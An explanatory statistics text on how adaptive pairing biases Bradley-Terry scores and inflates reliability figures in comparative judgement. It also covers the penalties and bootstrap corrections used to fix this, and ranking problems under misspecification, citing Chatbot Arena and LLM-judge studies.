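To isolate the effect of the schedule, Hamilton and Tawn simulated assessments in which the Bradley-Terry model was exactly true. Each assessment had 100 items and 20 rounds, with every item in one comparison per round, for a total of 1,000 comparisons. The true scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, and their distribution was either normal, split into two clusters, or skewed. For each distribution, Hamilton and Tawn paired items either at random or by a Swiss rule. They ran each of the six combinations 1,000 times.

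They fitted every dataset with four different penalties. Each penalty adds a quantity $a_i$ to item $i$'s wins before the fit:

$$w_i + a_i = \sum_{j} m_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

For a strong item $a_i$ is negative, so the fit treats it as having won slightly less often than it did.

| Penalty | Quantity added to the wins | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| ε-adjustment | $\varepsilon\,(1-2w_i/m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the item's number of comparisons | $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
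| α-adjustment | $\alpha\,(1-2\bar p_i)$, where $\bar p_i$ is the item's average fitted chance of beating each other item | $\alpha=0.3$ |
| Dummy item | $c_0\,(1-2p_{i0})$, where $p_{i0}$ is its fitted chance of beating an item with score 0 | $c_0=0.25$ |
| Firth's penalty | $\tfrac12\sum_j h_{ij}(1-2p_{ij})$, where $h_{ij}$ is the leverage of the pair, meaning how strongly its results influence their own fitted value | none |

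The software used by the school platform No More Marking applies the ε-adjustment by default, and Hamilton and Tawn believe it is the most common penalty in comparative judgement. Penalties are also routine when AI judges compare texts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) mentions them as a standard treatment for small samples and for items that win or lose all their comparisons.

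All four penalties kept bias and error low under random pairing. Under Swiss pairing, they all overestimated high scores and underestimated low ones, but the α-adjustment's bias was much smaller. Only the α-adjustment produced fitted scores with a standard deviation close to the true value of 2, and its mean absolute error was clearly the lowest. The result held for all three distributions, and a reanalysis of real essay judgments also favoured the α-adjustment.

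### Why the α-adjustment did best

The ε-adjustment can correct too little under Swiss pairing. For example, an item with a score of 3.4 in the normally distributed simulation would beat about 90% of randomly chosen opponents. Under random pairing it wins about 18 of 20 comparisons, and the ε-adjustment subtracts $0.3\times(2\times0.9-1)=0.24$ of a win. Under Swiss pairing it faces opponents of similar strength and may win 12 of 20. The ε-adjustment then subtracts only 0.06 of a win, although these results need more correction. The α-adjustment subtracts 0.24 in both cases because it depends on the item's fitted chance of winning against all the other items, including those it was never compared with.

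Penalties can also be read as imaginary ties added to the data. The α-adjustment adds a small fraction of a tie between every two items, including the best and the worst, which pulls the ends of the scale together strongly. The ε-adjustment has nearly the same effect as adding ties between each item and the opponents it met. Under random pairing, those opponents represent the whole list, so the two penalties behave alike. Under Swiss pairing, most opponents have similar scores, so a tie is already close to the model's prediction and the added ties pull the scores together less.

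Firth's penalty has the same weakness. It adds the equivalent of 99 ties to the 1,000 comparisons in the simulation, more than three times as many as the α-adjustment, but only between items that have been compared. David Firth derived it in 1993 to remove the leading part of the bias, and the derivation requires the average information over all the datasets that could have occurred. That average equals the information calculated from the observed pairs when the schedule is fixed or random, but not when pairing is adaptive. Hamilton and Tawn used the observed value because nobody knows how to calculate the average for a realistic selection rule.

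Hamilton and Tawn explain the success of the α-adjustment by how the pairs are chosen. Under an adaptive rule, two items that meet are probably similar in strength, so each meeting could be treated as additional evidence by multiplying the likelihood by the probability that the pair would meet. The α-adjustment multiplies the likelihood by $[p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})]^{\alpha/(n-1)}$ for every pair among $n$ items. This factor is largest for evenly matched pairs. When Hamilton and Tawn counted how often each pair met in their simulated Swiss tournaments, the pattern of counts was much closer to this factor than to the corresponding factor for the dummy item.

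This is a way to choose a penalty, not a consequence of probability theory, since the exact likelihood contains no such term. The comparison with the dummy item is also slightly uneven, because at the very top of the scale the α-adjustment subtracts up to 0.30 of a win and the dummy item at most 0.25. These constants may account for some of the difference.

No single value of $\alpha$ suits every rule for choosing pairs. Hamilton and Tawn suggest 0.3 to 0.5 for adaptive data, and tentatively 0.5 if the analyst does not know how the software chose the pairs. For random pairing they prefer Firth's penalty, which needs no arbitrary constant.

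### Correcting the scores by rerunning the assessment

If the selection rule is known, a computer can estimate the bias by simulating the whole assessment with known scores. This method is called a bootstrap correction.

1. Fit the scores to the real data, preferably with the α-adjustment.
2. Treat these fitted scores as true and simulate a new assessment. Under a Swiss rule, keep the real first round of pairs and let the rule choose all later pairs from the simulated results. Under random pairing, keep the entire schedule.
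3. Fit the simulated data in the same way as the real data.
4. Repeat the simulation many times and average the fitted scores for each item.
5. Subtract the average excess over the starting score.

If $\hat s_i$ is the original estimate and $\hat s_i^{(b)}$ the estimate from the $b$-th of $n_b$ simulations, the corrected score is

$$\hat s_i-\Big(\frac1{n_b}\sum_b \hat s_i^{(b)}-\hat s_i\Big).$$

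Suppose an essay has a fitted score of 3.6, and simulations in which its true score is 3.6 produce an average estimate of 4.2. The procedure overestimates the score by 0.6 in these simulations, so the corrected score is 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0.

The simulations have to rerun the selection rule because adaptive choice is the source of the extra bias. Reusing the entire real Swiss schedule would treat the pairs as fixed in advance and miss that bias. The first round can be reused because its pairs do not depend on any results.

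Hamilton and Tawn tested the correction on 100 simulated assessments for each of the six combinations, with 40 reruns of each assessment. Bias fell to nearly zero in all six combinations, whichever penalty they used for the initial fit. The mean absolute error also fell substantially under Swiss pairing, but under random pairing the correction was little better than a penalty alone. The reruns also provide a confidence interval for each item, which is useful because the usual formulas are unreliable with so few comparisons.

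The main practical obstacle is that platforms do not always publish the complete selection rule, which the analyst needs for the test. Also, both the original data and the reruns came from a Bradley-Terry model with independent outcomes. If real raters depart from that model, the reruns will not reproduce the resulting bias.

### When promising items get more comparisons

A theorem about adaptive data seems to imply the opposite. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) studies experiments that repeatedly choose among several options, such as medical treatments, and sample the promising ones more often. It proves that every option's observed average is at or below its true mean in expectation.

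In the smallest case, an item gets a second comparison only if it wins the first. Let $p$ be its chance of winning each time. With probability $1-p$ it loses, and its win rate stays at 0. With probability $p(1-p)$ it wins and then loses, for a win rate of ½. With probability $p^2$ it wins both. The expected win rate is

$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)+p^2=\frac{p(1+p)}{2},$$

which is 0.375 when $p$ is 0.5. A lucky start leads to another comparison, which tends to bring the average back towards the truth. An unlucky start is final.

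The theorem has two conditions. If the rule would choose an option at a given average, it must also choose that option at a higher average, all else being equal. If the rule passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Many standard rules meet both conditions, including always choosing the option with the best average so far. Nie and colleagues simulated that rule with five options whose true averages ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 and whose individual results had a standard deviation of 1. The bias was −0.35 after 20 samples.

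Shin and colleagues give an exact formula that explains when this happens. If $N$ is the number of comparisons an item gets and $\hat\mu$ its observed win rate, then

$$\text{bias of }\hat\mu=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{E[N]}.$$

In the small example the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of comparisons is 1.5, which gives a bias of −0.125, as before. The formula assumes that every comparison has the same chance of a win.

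The downward bias depends on $N$ varying with the results, so it is absent from the Swiss simulation, where every item gets exactly 20 comparisons. The strength of the opponents does vary, but a Bradley-Terry score accounts for that, unlike a plain win rate. The stretching comes from errors in the opponents' scores, which the theorem of Nie and colleagues does not cover because it concerns averages of results from a fixed source.

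Many real schemes vary both the number of comparisons and the opponents, so the two effects can occur together. Stopping rules can also bias the estimates. Shin and colleagues simulated an experiment that sampled two options in turn and stopped once one particular option was clearly ahead. That option's average came out too high and the other's too low. By the same formula, an algorithm that stops testing an item once its win rate is far enough from a cutoff will report win rates that are too extreme, since a strong item with a lucky start gets fewer comparisons. The confidence bands of Heckel and colleagues still hold at their stated level, but the win rate in the middle of the band is a biased estimate.

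Picking the winner afterwards adds an upward bias. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 averages 1.54. Each item's average can therefore be too low in expectation while the winner's average is too high. Shin and colleagues prove that the winner's average is always too high under a widely used rule for finding the best option, even though that rule also samples promising options more.

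One remedy is to use separate results for selection and estimation. In pairwise comparison, two raters could judge every chosen pair, with one judgment guiding the next choice and the other going into the fit. The second set of judgments can then be treated as if the schedule had been fixed in advance, so only the ordinary bias of a small sample remains. However, this leaves half of the data out of the fit. When Nie and colleagues simulated short experiments of 8 to 40 samples, splitting the data raised the mean squared error by 1% to 35%. Their alternative adds random noise to the selection rule and includes the rule's choices in the likelihood. In the same short experiments, it removed at least 82% of the bias and lowered the mean squared error by 1% to 60%. With 1,000 samples, under the rule that always chooses the best average so far, splitting lowered the error by 5% to 10% and the alternative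 lowered it by about 99%. Both methods must be in place before collection starts, so neither can correct an existing dataset.

### What a Bayesian analysis can ignore

A Bayesian analysis multiplies the likelihood by a prior distribution for the scores. Since the selection factor does not contain the scores, it cancels when the product is rescaled into a probability distribution. The same comparisons therefore give the same posterior whether the pairs were chosen by a Swiss rule or at random. *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation* uses Donald Rubin's 1976 concept of "ignorable" missing data to examine when this holds for educational tests that choose questions adaptively.

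The analysis has to include every result that the pair-selection rule used, and the rule must not have used other information about the items' quality. For example, if a coordinator pairs essays by last year's marks, the pairings carry information about the scores that an analysis without those marks leaves out.

Estimates that ignore the selection rule can still be biased, because the rule affects their average over datasets even though it doesn't change the posterior given the data. In the earlier example, an item gets a second comparison only if it wins the first. If every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any results, the posterior mean is 1/3 after a single loss, 1/2 after a win and a loss, and 3/4 after two wins. These figures are right in the sense that, among items with values of $p$ drawn from this distribution, those that lose their only comparison have an average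 $p$ of exactly 1/3. But for an item with $p=0.5$, the posterior mean averages 0.479 over repeated collections, whereas it would average 0.5 if every item got two comparisons regardless.

If the prior and the model are correct, a Bayesian analysis protects against exaggerating the spread of the scores. Under any selection rule that meets the two requirements, the variance of the true scores equals the variance of their posterior means plus the average posterior variance, so the posterior means are on average less spread out than the true scores. The stretched scores in the Swiss simulation do not contradict this. Three of the four penalties there correspond to Bayesian priors: the α-adjustment to a prior on each pair's win probability, the dummy item to a prior on each item's chance of beating an average item, and Firth's to a standard "uninformative" prior. None of these priors matched the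 distribution that generated the simulated scores. With adaptive data, a prior that is too weak leaves much of the stretching in place.

*Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) discusses an extreme case of this, due to the statistician Philip Dawid. An analyst estimates a mean from a single measurement with a standard deviation of 1, but only if the measurement is positive. If the true mean is 0, the measurements that pass this filter average 0.80, and with a very wide prior, each estimate is almost equal to the measurement itself. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) makes a related distinction. Reporting only the successful experiments leaves the posterior valid if a new true value is drawn for each experiment, but if all the experiments share the same true value, the analysis has to account for the selection.

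Dropping some of the data also removes the protection against selection bias. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, give an example with ten related treatments. The true effects have a variance of 1, half of which the treatments share, and the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2. If the largest measured effect is 3.25, an analyst who uses only that number and ignores how it was selected would estimate the true effect as 0.65. Accounting for the selection lowers the estimate to 0.40. An analyst who models all ten results doesn't need to adjust for having picked the largest, because the other nine already contain the information that the selection would add.

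## Why do adaptive comparisons look more reliable than they are?

Examiners who use pairwise comparison usually measure the quality of their results with one reliability figure. They use it to decide when they have enough judgments, and advocates of adaptive pairing have cited it as evidence that their method is better than ordinary marking. The figure rises as the estimated scores spread out. Adaptive pairing spreads the scores out, so it raises the figure even when the scores are no more accurate.

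The figure is scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in the scores that reflects true differences between items. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, write it as

$$\text{SSR}=\frac{SD^2-MSE}{SD^2}.$$

Here $SD^2$ is the variance of the estimated scores, and $MSE$ is the average of their squared standard errors. If each estimate is the true score plus an independent error, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true scores plus the error variance, so the numerator estimates the variance of the true scores. An SSR near 0 means chance alone could explain the spread of the scores, and an SSR near 1 means chance explains hardly any of it. Researchers usually accept values above 0.7 and regard values above 0.9 as very high.

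*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the first trial of the fully developed adaptive method, in which 28 raters compared 357 portfolios of school design work. The estimated scores had a standard deviation of almost 3, and their average standard error was about 0.67. The ratio was 4.45, so SSR was about $1-1/4.45^2=0.95$. If the scores had been half as spread out, with the same standard errors, SSR would have been 0.80.

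### Why the standard errors do not compensate

Standard errors don't grow enough to cancel out the stretching. To see why, suppose all items are equally good and every judgment is a coin toss, so SSR should be zero. As in the Swiss example, an item's fitted score is roughly the average fitted score of its opponents plus four times its luck, where luck is now its win rate minus one half. After $m$ comparisons, the luck term has a variance of $4/m$. The information in $m$ even comparisons is $m/4$, so the squared standard error is also $4/m$ if we treat the opponents' scores as known. Under random pairing, the opponents' scores average about zero, so the variance of the scores matches the squared standard error and SSR is close to zero.

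Now suppose the selection rule gives each item opponents whose fitted scores average a fraction $\rho$ of its own. The approximation becomes

$$\hat s_i\approx\rho\,\hat s_i+4\times\text{luck},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat s_i\approx\frac{4\times\text{luck}}{1-\rho}.$$

The variance of the scores grows to $(4/m)/(1-\rho)^2$. The standard error hardly changes, because it depends on the fitted win probabilities of the pairs that raters actually compared. For well-matched items these stay close to one half, however far the pair lies from the middle of the scale. Therefore

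$$\text{SSR}\approx 1-(1-\rho)^2.$$

If opponents' scores average half of the item's own, deciding comparisons by coin toss produces an SSR of 0.75. Bramley and Wheadon simulated adaptive judgement with random data and obtained SSRs above 0.8. In the approximation used here, an SSR of 0.8 corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.55.

Random pairing partly guards against this. If the fitted scores are too far apart, many of the compared pairs have fitted win probabilities near 0 or 1. Those pairs provide less information, so the standard errors rise and SSR falls. Adaptive selection avoids such pairs, so it lacks this safeguard.

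A fuller calculation would account for uncertainty in the opponents' scores and give larger standard errors, especially if raters mostly compare neighbours. But it would still treat the schedule as fixed in advance, so it would leave out the effect of choosing comparisons adaptively.

### The same essays under adaptive and random pairing

Pollitt objected in 2015 that Tom Bramley's simulations did not represent real assessments. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello answered with an experiment on 150 essays from the 2014 GCSE in English, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, candidates wrote a diary entry or blog of about 500 words, which examiners originally marked out of 40. Bramley and Vitello collected three sets of comparisons from examiners at one exam board, according to Hamilton and Tawn.

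| | Adaptive | All-play-all | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 150 | 20 of the 150 | 150 |
| Raters | 18 | 17, from the adaptive group | 16 others |
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 17 | 13.3 |

The adaptive set used a version of the progressive rule, random at first and then increasingly adaptive. For the all-play-all set, 19 raters were to make ten judgments each, enough to cover all 190 pairs of the 20 essays once. One rater dropped out. Bramley and Vitello discarded the work of another, who averaged one second per judgment and often disagreed with the rest.

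Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, reported an SSR of 0.97 for the adaptive data, 0.70 for the random data, and 0.82 for the all-play-all comparisons, which they used to measure how far the adaptive scale had stretched. In their final analysis, the SSR was 0.72 for the random data and 0.84 for the all-play-all comparisons.

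Most of the gap between the SSR of 0.97 in the adaptive data and 0.70 in the random data comes from the wider spread of the adaptive scores. The reported scores had a standard deviation of 4.65 in the adaptive data and 1.77 in the random data, so the adaptive variance was about seven times as large. Better matching also reduced the errors, but by a smaller factor. The SSR formula implies an average squared standard error of about 0.65 in the adaptive data and 0.9 in the random data.

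Vitello and Bramley also compared both scales with the Principal Examiner's marks for the same essays and for a different essay. The random scale correlated slightly better with these marks than the adaptive one. Separate groups of raters produced the two scales, so such a small difference could come from the raters rather than the pairing. But if the adaptive scores were as precise as a reliability of 0.97 implies, we would expect them to correlate better with these marks than scores with a reliability of 0.70.

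Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed the judgments with the penalties they had tested in simulation. They also fitted all three sets together, which gave 31.3 comparisons per essay. The table gives the standard deviation of the fitted scores.

| Penalty | Adaptive | Random | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | no finite fit | 1.52 |
| Firth's penalty | 4.02 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| ε-adjustment, 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
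| Dummy item, 0.25 | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| α-adjustment, 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

Without a penalty, the adaptive data imply that an essay one standard deviation better than another would win 99% of the time, compared with 82% for the combined data. Using the combined data's standard deviation of 1.52 and leaving the adaptive standard errors unchanged would lower SSR from 0.97 to about 0.72. The original analysis produced a higher SSR from the adaptive data alone than from all the data, even though the full data had more than twice as many comparisons and should have given more reliable scores.

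The ε-adjustment left the adaptive standard deviation at 3.76. The α-adjustment reduced it to 1.91 at its usual strength and to 1.43 at the higher strength of 0.5. The last figure is within the range of 1.24 to 1.45 that the penalties gave for the combined data. However, Hamilton and Tawn chose 0.5 to produce this match, so the match doesn't independently confirm the choice. At the same strength, the random scale appears to shrink too far. The combined data are also an imperfect benchmark, because nearly half of their comparisons are adaptive.

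A check on individual essays supports the same ordering of methods. The 20 essays in the all-play-all set averaged 45 comparisons each in the combined data, enough for fairly precise scores. The adaptive data alone came much closer to those scores with the α-adjustment than with any other penalty. In the random data, all four penalties performed about equally well.

### The advocates' reply

As part of his defence, Pollitt ran his own simulations, using a spread of true scores taken from earlier adaptive studies. Bramley considered this circular, because the dispute was about whether adaptive selection had inflated the spread in those studies.

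Pollitt and his colleagues had also supported adaptive judgement by comparing it to computerised testing, where choosing questions adaptively can halve the length of a test at the same accuracy. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a computerised test normally uses questions whose difficulty is already known from earlier candidates. In adaptive judgement, the scores of the essays an essay is compared with also have to be estimated, and errors in those estimates affect its own score.

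Digital Assess, the company behind the software, nevertheless found a similar problem in its own work. Kimbell recounts that the original algorithm ran four Swiss rounds and then chose pairs about 0.67 apart in estimated score, which gives the stronger item odds of 2 to 1. Rangel-Smith and Lynch, of the software team, simulated sessions of 40 rounds with 100 items, varying this gap and the spread of the true scores. SSR was too high for about the first ten rounds under every setting. Adaptive pairing inflated SSR more than random pairing did when the true scores were close together, but it reached a given true reliability ten rounds sooner when they were widely spread.

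They recommended a minimum gap of 1.5 to 2.5 between the estimated scores of paired items, and advised users not to trust SSR before round 15 with a gap of 1.5, or before round 12 with a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds would then remove the inflation, assuming the true scores had a standard deviation of 1.9, which he thought realistic.

Bramley then asked whether adaptive selection was still worth having, which seems a serious question given how little information widely spaced pairs yield. With a standard deviation of 1.9, a random pair yields 0.125 units of information on average, compared with 0.22 for a pair 0.67 apart, 0.15 for a pair 1.5 apart and 0.07 for a pair 2.5 apart. If the estimated gaps are accurate, the safer setting of 1.5 gathers about a fifth more information per judgment than random pairing, and the setting of 2.5 gathers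 little more than half as much. The true gaps will often be smaller than the estimated ones, which improves these figures somewhat. Kimbell answers that users should adjust the degree of adaptivity rather than treat it as all or nothing. That is reasonable when items differ widely in quality, but an inflated scale makes it hard to tell beforehand whether they do.

The main platforms drew different conclusions. No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme. RM Education acquired the Digital Assess algorithm and made the recommended changes in its product, RM Compare. RM Compare's *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement* credits Bramley's critique with strengthening the method.

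Some current advice could bring back part of the problem. RM Compare's *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* encourages users to watch SSR during a session and add rounds only if it is still below their threshold. Because SSR fluctuates from round to round, a session that stops as soon as it reaches the threshold tends to stop when SSR is too high. The risk is greatest in the early rounds, when SSR is most inflated, so a fixed minimum number of rounds reduces the risk.

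Another option is to stop when the standard errors are small enough. Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, simulated this rule with limits of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Stretched scores cannot trigger it early, as they can with SSR, because the rule does not directly use the spread of the scores. But it requires a lot of judging. Even with perfectly matched pairs, reaching a standard error of 0.40 takes 25 comparisons per item, and reaching 0.30 takes about 44.

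### Comparing one group of raters with another

Reliability can also be measured without standard errors. If two groups of raters independently judge the same items, the correlation between their scores measures how far they agree. Stretching one group's scores by a constant factor raises SSR but leaves this correlation unchanged.

Digital Assess, working with the International Baccalaureate, had two teams judge the same essays on the theory of knowledge. Scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.95. If that had been the true reliability and the teams had shared the same standard, their scores should have correlated at about 0.95, but the correlation was 0.64. In two mathematics studies that used the same algorithm, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87, much closer to the SSR of around 0.9. Disagreement between the teams about what makes a good essay may explain some of the gap in the essay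 study, since SSR can also be too high when raters apply different standards.

Recruiting a second team is expensive, so researchers more often split their existing raters at random into two groups, fit the Bradley-Terry model to each group's judgments, and correlate the two sets of scores. They repeat this 100 or 1,000 times and report the average correlation as the split-half reliability.

Each half contains only half the judgments, so the correlation between the halves underestimates the reliability of the full dataset. In the standard theory, if the full scores have a reliability of 0.80, the halves will correlate at only 0.67. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this by converting a split-half correlation $r$ into an estimate of $2r/(1+r)$ for the full data. Kinnear and colleagues note that the formula is usually justified for tests made up of separate questions, so its accuracy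 for pairwise comparison needs checking.

For adaptive data, splitting the raters into two halves afterwards is a weaker check than running two separate sessions. Suppose an essay gets lucky wins from raters who end up in the first half. The selection rule then pairs it with other successful essays, including when raters in the second half judge it. Some of those opponents were successful because they got lucky wins from second-half raters, which raises the first essay's score in that half too. The halves can therefore agree to some extent even when every judgment is random.

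With non-adaptive data, SSR and split-half correlations agree reasonably well on average. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, analysed 27 datasets with an average SSR of 0.80. They found no consistent difference between the SSR of one half of the data and the correlation between the halves, with limits of roughly 0.3 in either direction. At the outermost limits, the SSR of the full data ranged from about 0.1 below the split-half correlation to 0.4 above it. The middle of that range is close to the 0.13 drop expected from halving the data at an SSR of 0.80.

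Verhavert and colleagues call a difference of up to 0.3 small. That seems generous for a statistic people use to decide whether an assessment is good enough, since 0.6 and 0.9 differ by that much. Their halves were also not fully independent, because the software avoided sending out the same pair twice. In the five assessments where separate groups of raters judged the same items, the limits ran from about −0.15 to 0.3.

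Neither statistic shows whether raters judged the intended quality. Two groups of raters who both reward neat structure over depth will agree and produce a high SSR. RM Compare gives users the same warning and suggests comparing the ranking with marks from a scoring guide, much as Vitello and Bramley did with the Principal Examiner's marks.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Earlier advice ranged from 10 to 41 comparisons per item. For 100 essays, that means 500 to 2,050 judgments, because each judgment compares two essays. Much of the disagreement comes from the recommendations' different aims.

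The figure of 41 comes from Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*. They simulated random pairing with 20 to 100 items and measured true reliability as the squared correlation between true and estimated scores. They then counted how many comparisons per item were needed for SSR to be at most a given amount below true reliability in 95% of cases. The table gives their recommendations, which assume 20 items and a true variance of 0.5, the most demanding case they considered for this advice.

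| Largest accepted shortfall in SSR | Comparisons per item |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 72 |
| 0.03 | 112 |
| 0.01 | more than 200 |

These numbers concern how well SSR estimates reliability, but the scores themselves may be good enough much earlier. In the simulations, the variance of the scores was often too high at first and took an average of 24 to 119 comparisons per item to become accurate, depending on the setting. SSR usually settled sooner, but with 30 equally good items it stayed above the true reliability until about 25 comparisons per item, even though the pairs were random. Crompvoets and colleagues therefore advise using SSR only if the pairing is not adaptive, the raters share a standard, and the true variance is at least 1.

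Kinnear and colleagues refitted 101 real datasets from a range of disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally sufficient. Verhavert's group had earlier analysed 49 assessments and suggested 10 to 14 comparisons for an SSR of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Kinnear and colleagues also found that researchers can use SSR as a substitute for agreement between groups of raters if they require at least 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

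For a classroom exercise with random pairing, ten comparisons per item and an SSR of 0.8 are a sensible target. An examination board that needs a precise reliability estimate should collect more comparisons or recruit a second team of judges. With adaptive pairing, the same SSR is much weaker evidence of reliability. The 15-round minimum that Bramley accepted comes from simulations of a single algorithm with a particular gap and spread of scores.

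## Does the choice of pairs still matter when data are plentiful?

If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the choice of pairs stops mattering with enough comparisons, because estimator bias shrinks and any set of pairs that connects all the items leads to the same scores. If the model is misspecified, the scores converge to a compromise that depends on how often raters compare each pair. An adaptive rule that mostly pairs items with similar scores can therefore lead to different scores from random pairing, no matter how many votes raters cast.

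### What the fit converges to

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what the compromise is. Let $q_{ij}$ be the true probability that item $i$ beats item $j$, and $p_{ij}$ the probability implied by the fitted scores. Let $\pi_{ij}$ be the share of all comparisons that go to this pair, whatever the outcome. Together these shares form the comparison distribution. With unlimited data, the average loss that Bradley-Terry training minimises is

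$$\text{constant}+\sum_{i<j}\pi_{ij}\left[q_{ij}\ln\frac{q_{ij}}{p_{ij}}+(1-q_{ij})\ln\frac{1-q_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}\right].$$

The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. It is zero when the model's probability equals the true one and grows as the model's probability moves away from it. If the true rate is 70%, a model that predicts 50% has a mismatch of 0.08, and one that predicts 30% has a mismatch of 0.34. The constant reflects how unpredictable the votes are, and the choice of scores doesn't affect it.

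The proof groups the votes by pair. In a fraction $q_{ij}$ of the comparisons between $i$ and $j$, item $i$ wins and the loss is $-\ln p_{ij}$. In the rest, $j$ wins and the loss is $-\ln(1-p_{ij})$. The average loss over the pair's comparisons equals the mismatch in the bracket plus a quantity that depends only on $q_{ij}$. Averaging over all pairs, weighted by each pair's share of the comparisons, gives the formula.

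If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, some set of scores matches the preference rates for every pair, so it doesn't matter how often raters compare each one. Otherwise, the fit reduces the mismatch on common pairs even if that increases it on rare ones, and a pair that raters never compare has no influence.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this with simulated preferences among 16 items. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that the model was no longer correct but its best-fitting scores stayed the same. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error of the learned scores relative to those best-fitting scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, compared with a fall from 6.9 to 2.8 points when the model was correct.

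### A three-item cycle

The effect is largest when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. The table shows the scores the model reaches with unlimited data.

| Share of comparisons (A–B, B–C, C–A) | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | Three-way tie |
| 35%, 35%, 30% | 0.04 | 0 | −0.04 | A, B, C |
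| 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 | A, B, C |
| 50%, 50%, none | 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | A, B, C |
| None, 50%, 50% | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | B, C, A |

With equal sampling, every item wins half of its comparisons, so equal scores match expected wins to observed wins. Equal scores have a mismatch of 0.08 on each pair. Scores of 0.85, 0 and −0.85 for A, B and C would fit the first two pairs perfectly, but they imply that A beats C 84% of the time when the true rate is 30%. The mismatch on that pair is 0.74, so the average over the three pairs rises to 0.25.

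If raters never compare C with A, that error doesn't affect the fit, and the ranking becomes A, B, C. If they compare only the last two pairs, A drops from first place to last, although nobody's preferences have changed. Even the mild imbalance in the second row puts A about 15 points ahead of C on the chess scale, the same gap as between first and third place in Arena's November ranking.

An analyst who has data on only two of the three pairs can't detect the problem, because the scores reproduce both observed win rates exactly and there is no third rate to check them against.

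### Wrong rankings without a cycle

*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that the ranking can be wrong even when the items have a clear order. The paper's result holds under strong stochastic transitivity, where an item higher in the true order does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent.

Suppose the true order of four items is A, B, C, D. Each item beats every lower one 60% of the time, except that A and B both beat D 90% of the time. Raters compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. A has odds of 1.5 against C, and C has odds of 1.5 against D, so the model gives A odds of 2.25 against D. B's odds against D are 9. The model therefore ranks B above A and predicts that B would beat A 80% of the time, when A actually beats B 60% of the time. More votes on the same three pairs would not correct the ranking and would only make it look more certain.

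Sampling all pairs equally prevents this. Tang and colleagues prove that the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average win rate. This is because the fit makes each item's expected win rate equal to its observed one, and when all items face the same opponents, an item with a higher score always has a higher expected win rate. Under strong transitivity, ranking by average win rate also gives the true order.

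### How far real preferences depart from the model

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight large datasets, including chess, tennis, Go and 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes, and rejected it on all eight. For most datasets, they fitted scores to a random half of the games and added these scores as extra information to a model of the other half. If Bradley-Terry were correct, the extra information could not improve the fit beyond chance. This version of the test did not reject Bradley-Terry for Arena and the card game Hearthstone, but a version with different extra information did.

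With this much data, a test can detect departures from the single-score model that are too small to matter. Predictive accuracy gives a better idea of their size. On the Arena votes, Elo had an average loss of 0.6607, slightly better than the 0.6619 of a method that estimates a separate win rate for every pair. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.693. On Hearthstone, the separate win rates did better, with a loss of 0.6853 against Elo's 0.6898. The departures on Arena are therefore small compared with the noise in individual votes, but the leading models are so close that a small error could still reorder them.

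When an AI judge compares language models, the choice of pairs can change the ranking. The benchmark AlpacaEval has a judge compare each model with one fixed baseline model and ranks the models by their win rates. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, ranked 20 models this way using different baselines, and the order changed with the baseline. When they tested sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's judgments formed cycles on 4% to 8% of the instructions, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%.

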